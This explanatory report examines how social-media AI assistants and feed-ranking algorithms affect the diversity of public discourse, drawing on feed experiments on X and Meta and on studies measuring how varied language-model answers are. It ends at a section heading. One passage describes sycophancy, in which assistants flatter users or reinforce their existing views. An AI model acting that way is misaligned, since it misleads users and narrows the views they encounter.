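# How AI assistants on social media influence public discourse, and how platforms could preserve diversity of perspectives

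## What does it mean for an AI assistant to shape public discourse?

AI assistants are products built on large language models that answer questions and explain, summarise or write text on request. Most people first used them on separate websites and apps, such as ChatGPT. Social media companies have since added their own, such as Grok on X and Meta AI on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Public discourse is the open exchange of claims and opinions on matters of common concern. An assistant shapes this discourse when people post, read or believe something different from what they would have without the assistant. The change may be tiny for any one person, and no one has to intend it.

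Most of the research stems from worries that assistants draw everybody towards the same views or that each user hears only views they already hold.

### One claim and the places where AI can act on it

Suppose Maria lives in a city that is about to vote on rent control, and she wants to post that rent control makes housing scarcer. She types a blunt sentence about her landlord, who sold their property last year, then taps a button to improve it. The AI assistant's draft is smoother, but it adds "some economists argue" and leaves out her landlord. She posts it under her own name, and her readers cannot tell which words were hers.

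A ranking model then scores the post against thousands of others for each person who might see it, placing it near the top of some feeds and leaving it out of others. One reader, new to the dispute, taps an icon for an explanation and gets a paragraph of background. He reads Maria's post as common sense if that paragraph opens with builders leaving the market, but as one side's talking point if it opens with tenants who kept their homes. Another reader tags the assistant in the thread to ask whether the claim is true, and everyone who opens the thread can read the reply. By evening there are four hundred replies, and a three-sentence summary of them leaves out a bricklayer's comment about the cost of permits, which two people liked.

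So AI can shape discourse when people draft posts, when software ranks them, and when readers ask for an explanation, a verdict or a summary. Posts can also feed into later AI answers. According to X's help page for Grok, the assistant can search public posts before it answers, and X may share public posts with xAI, Grok's developer, for training unless users opt out. Maria's polished sentence can therefore become a source for someone else's answer.

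### Choosing posts and composing answers

The ranking in Maria's case comes from a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each user. On a social platform, it typically gathers candidate posts, estimates how likely the user is to like, repost, answer or linger on each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. These measurable reactions are called engagement. The recommender system doesn't write the posts, and each one still carries an account's name, so a reader who distrusts the account can scroll past it.

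A large language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. X says Grok's models "predict the most likely word or symbol to follow a given text sequence". The model adds a word to the text, predicts again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further, with human reviewers involved, to give useful replies, and the company running the assistant can add standing instructions that users never see. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which the software fetches documents from the web or the platform itself and the model uses them to write its answer.

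When a reader asks about Maria's claim, the assistant makes many choices about what to include and how to present it. It may retrieve ten documents out of thousands and draw on three of them, and it has to put one point first. Two answers could contain the same four facts and still leave readers leaning opposite ways because of the order and the adjectives. A feed also selects, often severely, but it selects among posts, so an argument it buries still exists as a post. When an assistant omits an argument, the answer gives the reader no hint that there was one.

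How much this matters depends partly on whether readers check the sources. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of news habits, reports that 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, which suggests that roughly four in ten of those users click through regularly. People may well overstate how often they do this.

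Feeds also have a wider reach than private answers, since a feed affects everyone who opens the app and a private answer affects only the person who asked. The difference is smaller when assistants reply publicly in threads, and when the same technology runs both the feed and the assistant. X cites its own recommendations as an example of a feature that Grok powers, so Grok's technology now helps order posts as well as comment on them.

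### Homogenisation, echo chambers and filter bubbles

Epistemic homogenisation is a narrowing of the range of claims, framings and opinions that circulate in a population. It can happen without anyone changing sides. For example, people in a city might argue about rent control on a dozen different grounds one year and on only four the next, after many of them have asked the same two or three assistants about it.

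An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly meet views they already hold, sometimes because of whom they chose to follow or mute. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by automated personalisation. The idea is older than social media. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper tailored to one reader's tastes. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble", and in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) he predicted that algorithmic filtering would isolate people intellectually and fragment society.

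Assistants could plausibly contribute to either homogenisation or filter bubbles. They could homogenise discourse because a few systems answer a great many people, and similar questions may well bring similar answers. They could create filter bubbles through personalisation. X states that it may give xAI a user's profile, posts, engagement and past exchanges with Grok to tailor the assistant to that user, though a setting turns this off. Even without stored data, an assistant may reinforce a user's views through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter its user. For example, a user who asks *why* rent control makes housing scarcer shows in the question which answer they would like.

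At the extreme, homogenisation and filter bubbles contradict each other, because the first requires people to receive much the same text and the second requires them to receive different texts. In a real population, they can still occur together. If every supporter of rent control ends up repeating one argument and every opponent another, each side hears only its own argument, and a debate that had a dozen arguments now has two. The tension matters more for remedies, because giving every user an identical, carefully balanced answer would help with filter bubbles but might make homogenisation worse.

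### Three things that go by the name of diversity

Arguments about AI assistants and diversity often go wrong because "diversity" can mean several things. It can mean the number of distinct considerations in a single answer, the variety between the answers that different people get, or the variety among people's opinions. Inspecting an assistant's output cannot reveal the last of these.

Consider four residents of Maria's city, whose example shows how these can differ. Each rates their support for rent control from 0 to 10. Two start at 2 and two at 8. Four arguments are available, two for rent control and two against. The figures in the table and the residents' reactions are invented.

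| What the assistant gives, and how readers react | Arguments in each answer | Different answers among the four readers | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four arguments to everyone; readers keep the ones they like | 4 | 1 | 1, 1, 9, 9 |
| All four arguments to everyone; readers take the other side's seriously | 4 | 1 | 4, 4, 6, 6 |
| One argument each, for the reader's own side | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 9, 9 |
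| One argument each, against the reader's own side | 1 | 2 | 4, 4, 6, 6 |

Suppose the residents have been weighing the full answer fairly, and the company switches to telling each of them one thing they want to hear. Each answer becomes narrower, the answers start to differ from person to person, and opinions spread apart. If the residents had instead been picking out whatever suited them, and the company switched to giving each one a single argument from the other side, the answers would again narrow and start to differ, but opinions would draw together. Reversing either switch would reverse all three changes. More variety within answers need not reduce the variety between them, since an assistant could give everybody a different set of three arguments, but improving one of the three quantities does not guarantee improving another.

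This limits what any single study can establish. An experiment showing that several models give nearly the same answer to a question measures the variety among answers. That is a reason to suspect that people's opinions will converge, but showing that they do requires measuring those opinions.

Counting also needs some care. Epistemic diversity, in the sense researchers use for bodies of text, is the variety of distinct claims about the world, taking into account how evenly they occur. Imagine two threads of a hundred posts, both containing the same four arguments. In one thread each argument appears 25 times. In the other, one argument appears 97 times and the rest once each. A plain count gives four for both. A formula familiar from ecology squares each argument's share, adds the squares and divides one by the total, which yields an "effective number" of arguments:

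effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

This comes to 4 for the even thread and about 1.06 for the lopsided one, which is much closer to the impression someone would get from skimming it. An assistant could therefore cut diversity sharply just by repeating the most common argument, without removing any others.

### What the platforms offer in late 2026

On X, Grok covers most of the points in Maria's story. The trade site Social Media Today has described a Grok button in the sidebar, another in the window where users write posts, and an "explain this post" icon on every post. Users can also tag Grok in a post or reply to get a public answer, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported. According to X's help page, Grok is available in every country where X is, and may state falsehoods confidently, summarise wrongly or miss context.

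Meta has put more of its effort into search and private chat. Meta's *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook* (2026) announced AI Mode, a search tab where Meta AI answers questions using the opinions and recommendations people share publicly across the company's apps. As in the summary stage of the rent example, one answer stands in for many posts, but on a far larger scale. EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies* also mentions AI-generated summaries on Facebook, Threads and Instagram. Facebook's *Meet Creator Assistant* (2026) presents a conversational tool that suggests content ideas to creators based on their own material and audience.

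Meta AI became available in direct messages on Threads in July 2026, after Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (Fielding, 2026, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*). Users can send it a post and ask about it privately. According to *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (Ammon News, 2026), Meta was still testing public replies like Grok's in a handful of markets, and users could mute the account or hide its replies under their own posts.

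LinkedIn lets paying members use AI to improve their posts. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one example of how generative AI is becoming an intermediary between people online. This is called AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system drafts, edits, explains or summarises what people say to each other.

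### How many people get news this way

Few people deliberately go to AI chatbots for news yet. The Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report (2026) is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter on chatbots, weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and just 1% of respondents call AI their main source. The youngest respondents are about three times as likely as the oldest to use chatbots for news (17% against 5%). People on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) are also more likely than average to do so, probably because they already follow the news more closely.

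American figures are similar. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. The share is lower for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. About half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose.

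How people use chatbots for news bears on the rent example. In the Reuters Institute's data, 42% of those who get news from chatbots ask follow-up questions, the most common use, and a third ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. These people want interpretation at least as much as headlines, and an assistant's choice of emphasis can have the most effect when it interprets the news.

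All these surveys cover chatbots that people seek out, so they probably understate how many people read AI-written text about public affairs. For example, Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, finds that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes, five times the share who get news from chatbots that often, though not all of the summaries concern the news. Embedded assistants also reach people who weren't looking for them, and they do so on social and video networks, which the Reuters Institute now finds are the most widely used route to news.

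## Does the ranking of a feed change what people believe?

When researchers switched on X's ranking algorithm for people who had not been using it, some of their political opinions shifted. Switching it off for other users had no comparable effect, and earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no change in opinions. Explaining these results requires looking at how software picks the posts in a feed. X is the best-documented case because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, first in 2023 and repeatedly in 2026.

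### How X ranks posts

When someone opens the feed, X's software looks up whom they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers recent posts from the accounts they follow and searches the whole platform for others. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The 2025 version of the code gathered about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). A first round of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

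A ranking model then scores the remaining posts. According to the notes X (2026) published with its May release, this model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, an early model that xAI had made public. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including negative ones such as muting, blocking and reporting. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so the model relies on patterns in users' past behaviour and hardly at all on rules written by engineers. Sharing a design with Grok doesn't by itself give the ranking model the chat assistant's opinions.

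The software multiplies each chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5, and a model is ranking two posts about rent control for one reader's feed. The first post explains how a rent cap works, and the model predicts a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. The second mocks landlords, and the model predicts a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.08 chance of a reply.

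- Explanation: 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20
- Jeer: 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.45

The jeer ranks higher, although the reader is only half as likely to like it. This would remain true until the weight of a reply fell below about 0.83, which is less than the weight of a like. Actions such as reporting a post have negative weights, which can matter even when the action is unlikely. If the jeer also had a 0.01 chance of a report, and a report had a weight of −40, its score would drop to 0.05. These numbers are fictional, but the weights in any such formula reflect a judgement about which reactions are worth having. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that a platform can easily change the weights.

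Before the feed appears, the software lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It then selects the highest-scoring posts and removes any that are deleted, spam or violent.

None of these steps checks whether the posts disagree with each other. The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so ten posts by different people making the same argument about rent control would all keep their full scores. The rule about repeated authors brings more accounts into the feed, but not necessarily more arguments. However, the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found an experimental step in the May code, alongside the standard scorer, that favors a varied set of posts.

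### What the published code leaves out

The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) noted that the January 2026 release lacked the weights, the trained model, the training data and the advertising code. X has since published some of the missing parts. In May it added the advertising code and a miniature trained model that outsiders can run. In August it published its ranking weights, in which a reply counts for 5.0, down from 13.5. The August code also includes the system that filters out problematic content, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

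Even so, an outsider cannot calculate a real post's score for a real reader. In the rent example, an outsider could get the 1 and the 5 from the published weights but not the 0.10 and the 0.02, which depend on the model that X actually runs and on the reader's private history.

Bekavac and Mayer looked for gaps of this kind in the roughly 615,000 lines of the 2025 code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source. In 13 places, they reached a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since rewritten the system, so the count of 13 is out of date.

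Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). But even complete access would show only how X orders posts, and finding out how that order affects readers would still require experiments on people.

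### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large experiments of this sort took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta to change people's feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports results for 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. The researchers moved a random share of these users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Those who were moved spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the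 other) did not measurably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) tested the echo chamber idea more directly. Like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied about half of what a typical American user saw on Facebook. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers cut that content by about a third for a randomly chosen group. That group saw more from people and pages on the other political side, and less uncivil language. But none of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

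These large, careful studies are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of a different feed will change someone's politics during a presidential campaign. They are weaker evidence about how people came to hold their views, because the participants had already been using Meta's ranked feeds, often for years. Meta also made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science*, so the ranked feed in the comparison may have been tamer than usual.

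### Switching the algorithm on

X lets users choose between a ranked feed, which is the default, and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could therefore test the effects of switching feeds in both directions without the company's help. In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov recruited active American users, about 76% of whom were on the ranked feed and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

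The table shows the main differences Gauthier and colleagues found, in percentage points. Each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
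| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every figure for the switch to the ranked feed is statistically significant, but none for the switch away from it is. Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of all the policy and current events questions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small effect. Party identification and affective polarisation didn't change.

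The central result is imprecise despite the sample of 4,965, because the estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed. The shift in priorities could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats changed little, although the sample was too small to test that difference reliably.

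It makes sense that people's priorities shifted but their party loyalty didn't. Someone who sees many posts about crime can come to think it is the most urgent problem and still vote as they always have. Partisanship and dislike of the other party are harder to shift in a few weeks, though Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did change how much people disliked the other party by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed.

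The researchers also compared the contents of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, and a language model labelled them. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed, while news organisations' share of posts fell from about 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the ranked one. The average post in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes, as expected from a system that ranks by predicted engagement.

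All this happened more than two years before X published its Grok-based ranker. Musk has said the ranking has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. The conservative tilt of 2023 may have grown, shrunk or reversed since then. The tilt had already persisted through Musk's purchase of the company, since an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before it.

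### Why switching it off did not undo the shift

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A reader who tries the ranked feed might discover an activist who posts against rent control and follow her. If the reader then returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts still appear, because that feed consists of posts from followed accounts. The algorithm's earlier suggestions therefore still supply part of what the reader sees after it is turned off.

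The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists in particular, and no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the experiment, people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts on the chronological feed than people who had never left it. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, because people kept following the accounts they already followed.

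The X and Meta results could differ because ranking had already influenced whom people followed on Facebook and Instagram before 2020. Switching to a chronological feed would not have removed those accounts. Experiments in which people stop using Facebook offer some support for this explanation, because they remove the followed accounts along with the ranking. In one such experiment in 2018, political polarisation fell.

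However, each participant on X switched feeds at most once, so the claim that the effects last depends on comparing two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways that no survey measured, such as how much control they like to have over what they read. People also turn to X for politics more than they do to other social media, so Meta's ranking may have had less political influence to begin with. An experiment that switched the same people to a ranked feed and then back again would help to settle whether the effects last.

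### What people value and what they reply to

Engagement ranking can also favour posts that people wouldn't choose on reflection. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one and asked users which posts they wanted. Users only slightly preferred the posts that the ranking selected. They liked the political posts it selected less, and these tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

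Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at values instead in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, who reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

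The researchers measured the match between values with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings of the values are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and those in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between people's own values and those that the feed's ranking amplified. The mismatch with the amplified values was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. So people followed accounts that roughly shared their values, and the feed's ranking then amplified posts that, on the whole, matched those values less well.

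Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If the ranking treats an angry reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show more posts like the one that provoked it. The evidence for this step is limited, though. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, were replies. The study is also observational, and the researchers call for a causal test.

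Comments by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, point the same way. He said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). In July 2026, he said, X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier was describing his own team's work, but his account suggests that the 2024 findings may no longer describe the feed.

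These results are nearly the opposite of what the filter bubble theory predicts, since the ranking showed people more of what they objected to. That adds little diversity if those posts are the other side's most infuriating ones. Epstein told 404 Media that ranking by people's stated values instead might produce echo chambers of values.

### How much of the narrowing is the user's own?

On X, much of the one-sidedness in people's political feeds comes from the accounts they choose to follow. In data from Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, and 52.4% in those of Republicans and independents. The ranked feed raised these shares to 9.3% and 54.2%. By this measure, the algorithm slightly broadened the mix of views Democrats saw and slightly narrowed it for many of the others, but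 both changes were small compared with the 47-point gap between the two groups' chronological feeds.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an audit of X during the 2024 US election, which used 1,120 synthetic accounts. The For You feed amplified right-leaning content for every type of account, whatever its politics, so it doesn't seem to have simply shown people their own side. The 2023 experiment did find evidence of personalisation, though, since the feed promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other.

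The other main worry has been that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had bots copy the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing, especially when they had started from a heavily partisan viewer's history.

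Liu and colleagues (2025) ran what is probably the best recent experiment on filter bubbles, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. The exposure was brief, however, and the X experiment suggests that ranking may have a larger effect over weeks, as people follow new accounts.

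Users' own choices therefore seem to narrow exposure more than ranking does, at least in a feed studied at a single moment. Over a longer period the two are harder to separate, because ranking influences whom people follow, and its effect then looks like their own choice. X's ranking in 2023 also made the feeds of both political camps more conservative, whereas a filter bubble would have shown each camp more of its own views. That needn't make people's opinions more alike. If Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats stayed where they were, the distance between them on those issues probably grew.

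## How narrow is the range of answers that AI assistants give?

When researchers compared 27 language models with an ordinary Google search, every model produced a narrower range of claims than the search did. Models' answers have become more varied since 2022, however, and the most varied came fairly close to the search.

If an assistant's answers about rent control mostly repeat the same few claims, so will the explanations that social media users read beneath posts on the subject, however varied the posts are.

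The comparison comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measures the epistemic diversity of the models' answers by counting the distinct claims in a large collection of essays.

### From essays to a number

Wright and colleagues chose 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as free speech and nuclear weapons, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War and K-pop. They asked every model for information about each topic in 200 differently worded ways, such as by requesting an essay, to imitate many users asking about the same thing. Each model answered every request once from memory and once with retrieval, which produced 1.7 million answers.

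Another language model then split the answers into about 70 million single claims. For example, it would turn "rent caps protect tenants but discourage building" into one claim about tenants and one about building.

Next, software grouped claims with the same meaning. A claim joined a group if it and at least one member implied each other. This test is stricter than comparing wording. A sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the same sentence with "not" added scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity, although they contradict each other. Still, in an automated check, about 14% of the leftover claims should have been in a group, so the answers look somewhat more varied than they were.

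The researchers then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of each set of claims, a measure that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. The negative of the sum is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the next claim is harder to guess. Taking the exponential converts the entropy back into a number of claims. If four claims are equally frequent, each has a share of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 and the score is 4. If their shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.59 and the score is about 1.8. The squared-share formula used earlier for the two rent control threads would give only 1.4, because squaring makes small shares almost vanish. Hill-Shannon diversity gives rare claims more weight and is also easy to interpret, since a score twice as high means the range of claims is effectively twice as wide.

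One problem remained. A repetitive model reveals nearly everything it has to offer after a few hundred claims, while a varied model is still producing new ones. Stopping both at the same number of claims would therefore understate the varied model's lead. To avoid this, Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, which is roughly the chance that the next claim would belong to a group already in the sample:

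coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In this formula, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. For example, a sample of 100 claims with 10 groups of one and 5 groups of two has a coverage of about 0.90, so roughly one in ten further claims would be new. Before comparing the models' scores, the researchers randomly discarded claims from the better-covered samples until all the samples had the same coverage.

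### More varied than before, less varied than a search

Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models gave more diverse answers from one generation to the next, but Alibaba's Qwen models, the fourth family tested, did not. The largest increases came with the newest releases. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored more than five times as high on diversity as GPT-4o, from a year earlier.

For the search comparison, the researchers typed each topic into Google and took the top 40 pages. The table shows average scores per topic. The first two rows are estimates for a typical model.

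| Source of the claims | Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|
| Typical model answering from memory | about 940 |
| Typical model with retrieval | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

The search results were 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, calls GPT-5 18.7% less varied, but GPT-5's answers were actually 15.7% less diverse than the search results. The true gap is probably larger. The search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples, and the researchers could not add to them, so the search score is a minimum.

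Retrieval closes about 30% of the gap between a typical model and search. This suggests that tests of models working from memory exaggerate how narrow embedded assistants such as Grok are, since these assistants can look things up before they answer. But the models in this test retrieved ordinary web pages, whereas Grok can also draw on posts from X. Wright and colleagues also warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text fills the sources that models retrieve.

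Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones from the same families. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so reuse the same passages. If so, the models that perform best on other tests may not offer the widest range of information. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so it is hard to tell whether this result applies to ChatGPT.

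### Whose knowledge the answers contain

Wright and colleagues used topics from 12 countries. For eight of these countries, they traced where the models' claims came from by comparing claims made from memory with the English and local-language versions of Wikipedia. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local version significantly more for none. Someone who asks in English about a Brazilian president is therefore more likely to get the account written by English speakers than the one written by Brazilians.

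Retrieval widened the range of answers more for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from elsewhere. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across countries. The researchers searched from the US region, which may have hidden good sources on the countries that gained less. An assistant that always searches from the US region could widen its answers about American politics but leave its answers about Ethiopian politics almost as narrow as before.

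### How much the score can tell us

A score of 2,621 describes 200 pooled answers, but few people read 200 essays, or even 40 web pages, on the Falklands War. Someone who opens only the top search result may well encounter fewer claims than someone who reads one long answer from GPT-5. The comparison is more informative about large groups of people. If thousands of people ask a model about a topic, they will probably collectively see a narrower range of claims than if they had searched and read widely.

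The score also gives every claim equal weight, so the date the Berlin Wall fell counts as much as an argument about why it fell. A model could therefore raise its score by adding names and dates to its essays without adding any points of view. This may account for some of the progress since 2022.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. A model that invented a new birthplace for the Chinese poet Du Fu in every answer would score as highly diverse. If small models make more mistakes than large ones, this might explain part of their advantage. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

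The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the ranking is already old. If the trend has continued, some assistants people use in late 2026 may have caught up with the search baseline. The researchers also picked only subjects with a reasonably developed page on English Wikipedia, so models could do considerably worse on a dispute in one city, such as Maria's, about which little has been written.

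### Do rival companies' models give the same answers?

People who use different assistants could still encounter different claims, even if each assistant repeats itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens, using 100 open-ended requests chosen from 26,070 collected from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 models.

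Researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to advertise phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

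Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by that standard, because they share a subject, language and format. They searched answers from 43 of the original models for pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief.

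| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| To different requests | about 0.11 |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same request, from different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same request, from the same model | usually above 0.8 |

On this reading, most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 comes from answering the same question, but some convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, which used a setting meant to make the models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the high similarity within single models, with an average of 0.805 across 15 newer ones.

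The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the models' metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the answers and record what each one compared time to. Of 2,150 original answers, 90% mentioned a river, only 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving, and the rest used a long list of rarer images. In their own sample of 750 answers from newer models, 80% mentioned a river. Among the newer answers that offered just one metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86, by the same formula that Wright and colleagues used for claims. These results correct the description of the clusters, but the answers are still very concentrated. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the original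 argument look stronger than most of the other subjects would.

A comparison with human answers is still missing, and it matters because people have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests through a crowdsourcing site, but they left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. For now, it is reasonable to believe that rival models' answers are somewhat more alike than a shared question requires, but nobody has yet shown that they are more alike than people's answers.

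The results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding method to their own 1.7 million answers, they no longer found any effect of retrieval or model size, and most of the improvement over time disappeared. Embedding similarity depends more on whether two essays share a topic, such as the Berlin Wall, than on whether they make the same claims about it. For studying public discourse, counting claims is more useful than comparing embeddings.

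### Why answers converge

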